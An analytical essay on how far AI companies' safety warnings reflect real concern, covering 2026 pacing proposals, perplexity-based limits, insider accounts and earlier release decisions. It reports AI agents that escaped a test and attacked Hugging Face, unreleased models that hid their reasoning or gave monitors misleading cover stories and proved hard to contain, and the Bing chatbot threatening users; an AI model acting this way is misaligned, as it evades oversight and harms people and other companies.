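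He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. He wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented this. He also wanted democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. None of these proposals meant halting training. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing often depends on learning quickly about rivals' progress, and the evaluators could help provide that information.

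Amodei argued that AI developers could coordinate to slow down without losing commercial advantage or the United States' lead. If he was right, Anthropic risked little by calling for this, because it would slow down only alongside its rivals. Its promise to admit evaluators was better evidence of concern, because it made that promise without waiting for anyone else.

Altman agreed the same weekend and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk replied "Dario is right", and Hassabis and Nadella also expressed support (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new capabilities from public use. Holding back releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.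 Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concluded that neither Musk nor Altman had fully endorsed Amodei's plan.

Altman gave a longer explanation a few days later, which The Free Press Journal reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He feared both losing control of AI and letting one company or person use it to dominate everyone else. He said OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a run will be safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. He accepted that such measures would slow OpenAI down. He disagreed with Amodei about how much the companies needed from government. Altman saw no need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before starting work, though he thought international coordination would require official support.

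David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, made a similar point with much less sympathy. He wrote on 13 September that if unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, the companies should do so and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect established companies from newcomers. He also thought the companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

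Sacks was right that no law required Anthropic or OpenAI to keep up their pace. The usual reply, based on race models, is that a company achieves little by slowing down alone. That reply is weaker for the incident Amodei used as his example, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI could have reduced that danger by itself, whatever Google or Anthropic did. Unilateral caution makes more sense for accidents of this kind than for the risk that someone else builds an uncontrollable system first.

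Fear of lawsuits partly overlaps with fear of catastrophe. Leaders who wait because they fear being sued are still responding to the danger, but only to the harm for which a court might hold them liable.

Huang disagreed with the developers, most of whom buy his chips. He called warnings of human extinction "doomsday narratives" in an interview described in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Sacks told CBS News that caution was warranted but that the warnings were "becoming a panic". On 14 September, Trump phoned Huang during a conference in Los Angeles and told the audience that the whole thing was "a hoax" and that robots would not take over the world.

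### Trump, Vance, Xi and other politicians

The president's written remarks differed a little from what he said on the phone. Chitwood (2026), in *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*, quotes a social media post in which Trump insisted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also claimed that his administration had already stopped AI companies, including Anthropic, from doing bad or potentially bad things, and had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over them. So he accepted that AI companies could do harm, but he rejected the prospect of a takeover and the need for new rules. His main argument was that "whoever wins AI, wins", which would make slowing down a mistake even if some of the dangers were real.

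Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant to cast doubt on their judgement, but his question also weakens Sacks's argument. If the rules would ruin the leading companies, those companies are unlikely to want them as protection against newcomers.

JD Vance has made a similar accusation to Sacks's. Lovely, writing in 2024, named him and Senator Ted Cruz among the politicians who had recently argued that companies talk up the danger for their own benefit. Vance has since joined Trump's Super Intelligence Force. His earlier suspicion doesn't determine how he would respond to a finding about a specific model, but a company that brought him such a finding would have to overcome that suspicion.

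There is less evidence about Xi Jinping. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto attributes to him the remark that Amodei's call came from a "Cold War playbook". Alberto is a commentator giving a second-hand account, so it is uncertain whether Xi used the phrase. Alberto also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, whose writers called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Trump wrote that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI. Officials or official media in each country presented the same warnings as useful to the other country. Neither claim is much evidence of whether the warnings are correct, but both help explain why a leader might be reluctant to act on them.

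Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, adopted the language of the extinction statement in a speech in September 2023. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, finds no mention of societal collapse among the risks of AI in earlier official documents, such as an American one from 2016 and a Commission one from 2021. A few documents are not a proper count, but they fit his claim that the subject reached officials suddenly in 2023. He adds that von der Leyen praised voluntary rules in the same speech and within months was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. If his account is right, she adopted this language while her support for binding rules was falling.

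Members of the US Congress also talked about the problem more than they acted on it. By mid-September 2026, congressional leaders were saying something should be done, and politicians of both parties had backed limits on AI development. The ideas under discussion included rules against AI-assisted biological or nuclear attacks and a ban on superintelligence. Garekar found no firm plan and little will to regulate, even though voters were turning against AI less than seven weeks before the midterm elections.

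### The November proposals for common limits

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree to limit how capable their models become until they could monitor and understand them better. He wanted to base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

To calculate it, researchers give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability pᵢ that it gave to each piece of text ("token") that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

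log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A lower score means better prediction. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI disclosed scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct token was about 37% (e^−0.99) for GPT-3.5 and about 40% for GPT-4. OpenAI began to see striking abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity when scores fell below 0.8, or about 45%. Pachocki expected more new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68 but did not know what they would be.

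He reasoned that prediction improves smoothly, while dangerous abilities appear without warning. A developer can see its model's prediction score approaching 0.7 even if it doesn't know which abilities to test for, so it could agree in advance to stop there. Pachocki also warned that AI research systems might produce a burst of pre-training improvements as soon as 2027, too fast for monitoring to keep up.

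Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a limit, and Pachocki acknowledged several of them. Developers use different texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. The measure also misses improvements made after pre-training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 only on a limit slightly below GPT-4's score, it might not have slowed OpenAI at all while its models learned to reason and carry out long tasks. Pachocki did propose combining perplexity with other measurements, and the choice of those would matter a great deal.

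Publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer idea of OpenAI's progress, a drawback Pachocki acknowledged. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who often criticises the company, thanked it for revealing more than Anthropic had. OpenAI gave up much less by proposing a limit. Pachocki did not specify the milestone that would lift it, how to measure that milestone or who would check, according to a Reuters report relayed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that he set no initial limit or date.

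Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. On 30 November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned the idea into a broader proposal. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it became far too intelligent for people to understand. They therefore proposed that society limit how far AI can surpass people, and raise the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) also reports their statement that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future.

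That commitment goes further than anything in the 2023 extinction statement, but OpenAI would apparently decide for itself whether a system gave up human control. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the agreement. They also gave governments no specific role. The quotations in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* suggest they worried more that cautious developers would fall behind without shared standards.

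In some respects, OpenAI's leaders were bolder three years earlier. Their *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability. They also thought the world would eventually need an international authority, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, with power to audit the largest projects and restrict their use. The 2026 proposal has a more concrete measure but does not include an inspection body.

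Amodei (2026) published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a few hours before Altman and Brockman published theirs. He called for legislation covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement and the pace of development generally. Public agencies or licensed outsiders would be able to block the training or release of a model. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. He welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure but did not think the companies could regulate themselves. Anthropic also announced a delay in training its next model.

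By the end of November, the heads of two leading developers agreed on thresholds but disagreed about who should enforce them. This disagreement is large because a company can leave a voluntary agreement when a rival gets ahead, which, judging by the race models, is when it would most want to leave. A law is harder to escape, but it needs support from a government whose president had called the danger a hoax.

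### Belief, marketing or regulatory capture

Kayser-Bril and Sacks both think the companies have ulterior motives for their warnings, but they disagree about what those motives are. Kayser-Bril, who writes for the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the companies want to avoid regulation. Tobacco companies in the 1950s responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He thinks AI companies are cleverer, and talk about future extinction so that politicians pay less attention to discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms. Sacks thinks the companies want regulation that keeps out competitors. In October 2025 he accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A third charge is that companies call their products dangerous to make them look powerful.

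Kayser-Bril's best evidence is the letter of March 2023, in which Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models. None of them observed it. The timing also fits his theory of distraction, since European lawmakers were then negotiating the AI Act. But executives who sincerely wanted everyone to stop might also have carried on when nobody else did, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they meant the letter as a distraction or kept going because their competitors did. He offers no direct evidence that the letter's organisers intended to distract anyone.

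Lovely tested the charge that talk of extinction is marketing. If such talk helps technology companies, those that gained most from the AI boom should promote it most. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, yet Huang compared AI to a microwave. Among the heads of the largest technology firms, Lovely found that only Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Altman and Amodei became more cheerful as their companies grew, the opposite of what one would expect if their warnings were successful marketing.

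This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence about an individual developer. Nvidia sells chips to everyone and gains little from rules that favour one customer, while a leading developer might gain a lot from them. Lovely's findings also stop in 2024. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning profits and had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, yet Amodei was more alarmed than before, so commercial success no longer seemed to be keeping him quiet.

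The events of 2026 fit both sincere alarm and self-interest. A sincere leader would speak up after agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, but a leader looking for investors might also speak up shortly before a listing, and the two events came within a few months of each other. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. An industry-wide slowdown could preserve its lead. However, Amodei's decision to speak up while ahead also fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a company with a bigger lead can be more careful. Karpf's main point, that a company with so much at stake should not decide how fast everyone may go, holds in either case.

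The content of a proposal is a better clue to its motive than its timing. A company seeking protection from newcomers would want rules that are expensive for small developers. OpenAI's 2023 plan exempted models below a high capability threshold from licences and audits, and the evaluators Amodei proposes would work inside frontier developers, beginning with Anthropic. These proposals would do little to shut out small start-ups, but they could hinder a large rival trying to catch up, such as Meta, because limiting progress at the frontier would make it harder to overtake the leaders. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore more plausible as a claim about competition between large companies than about start-ups.

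Amodei also openly describes a commercial motive. He writes that he has recruited thousands of candidates and that many chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the same practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, a reputation for safety helps Anthropic hire and can also make rivals safer. But an executive who cared only about hiring would have a reason to cultivate the same reputation.

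In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) concluded that Amodei and Clark were sincere. This is the judgement of an editor with long experience of corporate spin, not the result of a test. He also reports an objection from Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks this makes matters worse. Shapira argues that a company that calls the technology dangerous and builds it anyway makes it seem acceptable for everyone else to build it.

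Shapira's objection shows that proving sincerity would not settle much, because Altman, Amodei and Musk may each think the world is safer with his own company in front. The warnings also commit the companies to little. The *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Those releases did not break Amodei's word or Altman's, because both had said that pacing didn't mean stopping, and neither had named a speed in September.

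## What private records and insiders reveal

When Altman and Amodei called for a slower pace in September, investors, regulators and rivals were listening. A message to a colleague has a smaller audience, which often knows the facts and can object if the writer distorts them. The writer usually doesn't expect the message to become public, so he has less reason to present a decision about money as one about safety. If executives bring up catastrophe while arguing about shares or salaries, the risk is more likely to be influencing them than if they mention it only in public.

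Outsiders see only a fraction of these messages. Most of the ones discussed here became public through a lawsuit, in which each side picks the documents that help its case. Many of the writers also switched to phone calls, so an email that doesn't mention safety is weak evidence that nobody discussed it.

Employees who speak out are also unrepresentative. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 researchers think it reckless. Ten of them resign and explain why, while 40 others leave for better pay and say nothing. The public then hears only from the ten, although 95% of the researchers didn't share their view. People who stay have a reason to play down concerns, since they have salaries and shares to protect. It therefore helps to separate what a witness saw, such as a refused request for chips, from what she concluded about her bosses' motives.

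### OpenAI's founding emails

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and later sued it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages from the court case and from two selections that OpenAI published in 2024. In the earliest, from May 2015, Altman told Musk he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. In June he called safety "a first-class requirement". In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

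These emails are weaker evidence of Altman's concern about safety than they look, because he was writing to Musk, whose help he wanted. Musk had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat the year before, so anyone seeking his help would have stressed safety, whether or not they worried about it.

Rivalry with Google's DeepMind had quicker effects. When Altman heard in December 2015 that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, the founders raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Two months later Musk told Brockman to raise pay further. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was still worried in December 2018, when he wrote in an email listed by Tech Emails, an archive of trial exhibits, that humanity's future was unfortunately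 in the hands of Demis Hassabis. His fear was partly about safety, since he thought the wrong person might control a very powerful technology. But it made him spend more and hurry, as a team with high enmity does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

In January 2016, the founders heard a more conventional safety argument. Someone whose name is redacted in the published version warned Musk that giving away AI research might increase the danger. Sutskever conceded much of this. He wrote that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, but should share everything for now, partly because that attracted recruits. Musk replied "Yup". The argument changed their plans only for a later date, when a successful company would also have commercial reasons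 for secrecy. Brockman put a similar reservation in an answer he drafted for a magazine's fact-checker that March, so the founders didn't hide it entirely.

By 2017 OpenAI's main problem was money. That July Sutskever listed what it needed to be "in the business of building safe AGI": the best results in the field each year, an increase from 600 to 5,000 graphics chips, more staff, and an overwhelming hardware advantage. Safety research was not on the list. He was asking for resources, so the omission doesn't prove much, but he evidently thought being first was itself a way to make the outcome safe.

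The founders therefore discussed a for-profit company, and Musk wanted initial control of it. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They objected that the proposed structure would let Musk end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They admitted they had kept quiet about this because they expected their shares to pay off within two or three years. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay.

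That email is the best evidence in the collection that worry about AI's consequences changed a decision. Sutskever and Brockman risked losing their main backer and their own shares by sending it. They were also bargaining over their own power, although in the same message they offered to give up equity and to be easy to fire. They feared a dictatorship rather than losing control of a machine.

In January 2018, OpenAI's founders were considering an initial coin offering, which would raise money by selling digital tokens. Altman told Musk that some of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about unintended effects, and that he wanted to consult everyone. Ten days later Musk refused to support the idea, saying it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, and Brockman replied that the others had been moving towards the same view. The founders heard the safety team's concerns and dropped the plan,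 but the recorded reason was the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

In the same reply, Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wanted more work on safety and rejected a race that might destroy the world. He made these points under the heading of the "moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool, in a plan to grow from about 40 people to 900 by the end of 2020. He seems to have considered concern about safety both valid and useful to OpenAI, and the emails don't show how much each view influenced him.

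### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk accused OpenAI in court of abandoning its founding mission for money. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict on 18 May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its non-profit structure. The verdict therefore does not establish whether OpenAI kept to its mission. Musk vowed to appeal.

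The trial produced valuable sworn testimony, but the lawyers decided what to ask. OpenAI had already published emails to argue that Musk wanted a for-profit company in 2017 and left when he couldn't have majority ownership and full control. Musk's lawyers concentrated on Altman's honesty. OpenAI's side brought a golden trophy of a donkey's rear, which had been given to an employee who was called a "jackass" for opposing Musk's push for speed.

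Both sides gained by making the other look greedy for power, so the exhibits probably make the founders seem more concerned with control, relative to everything else, than they were. Both sides had little reason to include emails about a routine safety review, though such records would help most in judging how OpenAI makes decisions.

### Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified at the trial that the board acted because of a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to its oversight, rather than any single cause (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever, who was also a director, testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering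 proof*, 2026). In a 52-page memo to the board, he accused Altman of setting executives against one another.

Safety figured mostly indirectly in Altman's dismissal from OpenAI. Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, according to a report carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said at the time that the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement on safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, found in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause it. OpenAI had an interest in that finding, but Toner's testimony doesn't really contradict it.

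These accounts are consistent if the directors had stopped trusting what Altman told them. A board that is supposed to put humanity ahead of profit can't do so if it doubts its chief executive's reports, even when no particular model is dangerous. None of this shows that the directors were trying to stop a launch. Altman denied the accusations at the trial, where he spoke of "misunderstandings" and testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

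Altman was back within five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever signed it too, and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. In court, Satya Nadella called the firing "amateur city" and said he never got a clear explanation of what Altman had failed to disclose, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

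The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not stop the staff from walking out or Microsoft from hiring them. Toner lost her seat and Altman kept his job. The episode is less informative about how employees regard safety, because many of them stood to make money from an approaching share sale and the directors never gave them detailed reasons, which left them no safety argument to accept or reject. A board that dismissed a chief executive over a documented test result might get a different response, though the company would still depend on Microsoft for its computers.

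### Resignations and letters from 2024 to July 2026

Jan Leike and Sutskever together led OpenAI's work on controlling future superhuman systems until both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team, which the company had promised a fifth of its compute, had been "sailing against the wind" and had at times struggled to get the chips it needed. He ran the team, so he was in an excellent position to know this. He also concluded that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which is harder to check because it is a judgement about the whole company.

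In reply, Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer answer, he and Brockman pointed to the work that had gone into releasing GPT-4 safely, and accepted that meeting their safety standard might delay future launches. OpenAI broke up the team that month. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival, which gave him a conflict of interest in anything he wrote about OpenAI afterwards, but he had made these complaints before announcing the move.

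In June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four of the current OpenAI employees. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have little duty to tell anyone, and use confidentiality agreements to keep staff from disclosing those risks. They asked for anonymous ways to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and for protection from retaliation.

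The signatories knew those agreements first-hand. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise in writing not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned, and it dropped the practice only in May 2024, after the press reported it. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, which he said put most of his family's wealth at risk. But the letter described no launch that went ahead against safety advice, so it is better evidence that the public record is incomplete than of what is missing. In response, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was crucial, and mentioned an anonymous hotline for staff.

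*Pacing the Frontier*, the employee statement of July 2026, directed its request at the US government instead of the signatories' employers. Its warnings about a runaway acceleration were forecasts by people who could watch it happening at work. Signing was a smaller sacrifice than resigning, and the statement gave executives little to refuse because it didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Amodei gave his own appeal in September nearly the same title, which at least suggests that supporting the idea was no longer risky at Anthropic.

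### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September, four days before that appeal, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people had seen his posts by the next day, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Coxon had worked on pre-training and that a former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher" who wasn't especially vocal about safety. His accusation is therefore more surprising than one from a longtime campaigner would be.

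He spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI. He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received any shares, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, Axios, 2026). He kept his OpenAI shares. When a Stanford professor asked him about them in November, he agreed that they were "blood money" and explained, "I like money, bro" (NDTV, *I Like Money, Bro*). This may hurt his moral standing, but owning OpenAI shares gives him no obvious motive to call the company reckless.

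The former Anthropic researcher wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately." He also said colleagues at Anthropic used the words "endgame" and "crunch time", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. If he is right, some public warnings are milder than what people believe, and the warnings are not simply marketing.

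Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, supported Jacob Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the risk from present models was low, and that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces both men's posts.

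Coxon's main accusation, that neither company is acting responsibly, rests more on inference. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or "skip steps in the oversight process". This is the same reasoning as in the race models, applied to a company he had known for four months. His warning that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 is also a forecast, and he acknowledged on CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction.

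He also compared his two employers. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. People at Anthropic, in his view, understood it well but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He told Mills there was perhaps "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing on. If Coxon is right, Anthropic's strong belief in the danger has not made it race any less, and may be a reason it races. An employee who had been at Anthropic for years might describe it differently.

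Neither company commented immediately. Amodei later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Critics suspected a coordinated campaign for rules that would favour the largest companies. Coxon says that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, and that some of them spread his posts. A publicity effort could explain the size of his audience, but it doesn't affect whether his colleagues said what he reports.

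By November he was no longer sure that he should have left. He thought he might have had more influence by staying to do safety research, and he did not rule out going back. He probably would not have considered returning if he believed that safety researchers had no effect inside these companies.

### Insiders who say that caution has won

Amodei made the most detailed case that safety concerns prevail in decisions at Anthropic when he answered Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who had asked what kind of company it really was. His examples included very aggressive filtering of biological content, a delay to the Mythos model, the clash with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices, but thinks that other considerations forced several of them. Amodei himself pointed out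 that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the abandonment of Anthropic's unilateral promise to slow or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Both lists can be accurate. Calvin's examples are mostly about how fast Anthropic builds, and a company can give up sales for safety while still building more powerful systems as fast as it can.

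Amodei knows the reasons for these decisions better than anyone, but he also has the most to gain from a flattering account of them. A mid-level employee with no shares would be a better witness. Such people rarely come forward with good news, because someone who saw a launch delayed for a good reason has no cause to resign or call a reporter over it. The public record therefore probably underrepresents cases in which safety staff got their way. This makes Coxon's remark that he had seen no compromise valuable, since he was a critic and it weakened his own case.

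### The Axios report of November 2026

The broadest insider account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), appeared on 24 November and cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. Mills names none of these sources, and it is unclear how many of them tested the models themselves and how many only heard about the results, or what share of the staff "many" represents.

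Some of the sources' claims are specific enough for the companies to confirm or deny from their own records. The sources said the models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Researchers normally monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or gave a misleading "cover story" to the people checking it. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

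Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. They may be right, but they were describing a choice they feared executives would make, not one executives had made. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that no executive's response to that charge was included.

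The companies did answer more generally. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to improve security. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out that neither company had announced a general halt. OpenAI had released two other models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a week before the article was published, and began adding a version of Sol to ChatGPT the day before publication.

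The article contains fairly good evidence that safety affects releases, although it reads as an accusation. Its sources said that two companies in fierce competition were holding back their strongest products because they had struggled to make them safe enough. Fear of liability could also lead companies to hold models back. Jensen Huang said that the civil and criminal penalties for a harmful model would be "incredible", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. A company also gives up less by holding a model back when it can use the model itself in the meantime. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Keeping a model from the public also does nothing to prevent it from helping to build its successor.

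## Releases before July 2026: when safety findings changed a launch and when they did not

Model launches are better documented publicly than what employees told Axios anonymously. A company releases a model on a known date, usually with some account of its tests, and journalists sometimes learn later what had worried its staff.

Many of the concerns in these cases were about harms far smaller than a catastrophe, such as fake news or voice fraud. A company could reasonably launch despite a small risk and still stop for a large one, so the older cases are mainly useful as evidence of how companies respond to warnings when a launch date is close.

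### Models that companies held back

OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only its smallest version. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam, or to impersonate others online. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had little competition at first, although two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August. Whatever its reasons for waiting, OpenAI gave up very little, because it wasn't selling GPT-2. Cynics usually attribute the delay to a desire for publicity, and OpenAI did get a lot of it.

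Anthropic gave up more in its first decision of this kind. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but held it back for about a year, using it for safety research instead. In a March 2023 essay, the company said it tried to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and Anthropic began to offer Claude, reasoning that it was no longer so far ahead of what the public already had.

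Anthropic lost the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, but nobody knew in 2022 how large a sacrifice that would later seem. Even OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be such a success. Anthropic was also barely a year old and might have struggled to serve millions of users. It had been concerned about starting a race, and that concern disappeared once another company had started one.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It said it had spent more than six months of that time making the model safer and better aligned, and it brought in over 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour. It is impossible to say how much of the wait was for safety, because the same training that taught GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests also made it a better product, and OpenAI never published an earlier planned launch date.

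On 11 July 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would delay its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, which it had planned to release the following week. He said the company needed time for more safety tests because published weights can't be taken back. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late. On the same day it published research in which its staff had retrained the model to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, to see how far a malicious user could get. They concluded that the retrained model stayed below the company's "High" danger level.

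The Chinese developer Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the day of Altman's announcement, so some people suspected that OpenAI wanted time to catch up. Altman had also already postponed the launch once, in June, for a research reason unrelated to safety. But three weeks is little time to make a model much more capable and about right for a round of tests, so I think safety is the more likely reason for the second delay.

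Companies came closest to cancelling a release in these years with voice-cloning tools. In March 2024 OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording, but gave it only to a small group of partners, citing the danger of impersonation in an election year. A year later it still had not released the tool widely. Meta had similarly described its speech model Voicebox in 2023 but withheld the model and code. Neither company gave up a major product, and releasing the tools would have carried an obvious risk of lawsuits over voice-cloning fraud.

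### Launches that went ahead

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented the launch as a challenge to Google, saying that day that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Within days the chatbot had threatened some users and told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft responded on 17 February by limiting conversations to five exchanges. A month later it confirmed that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4 while OpenAI was still preparing to release that model with its own safeguards.

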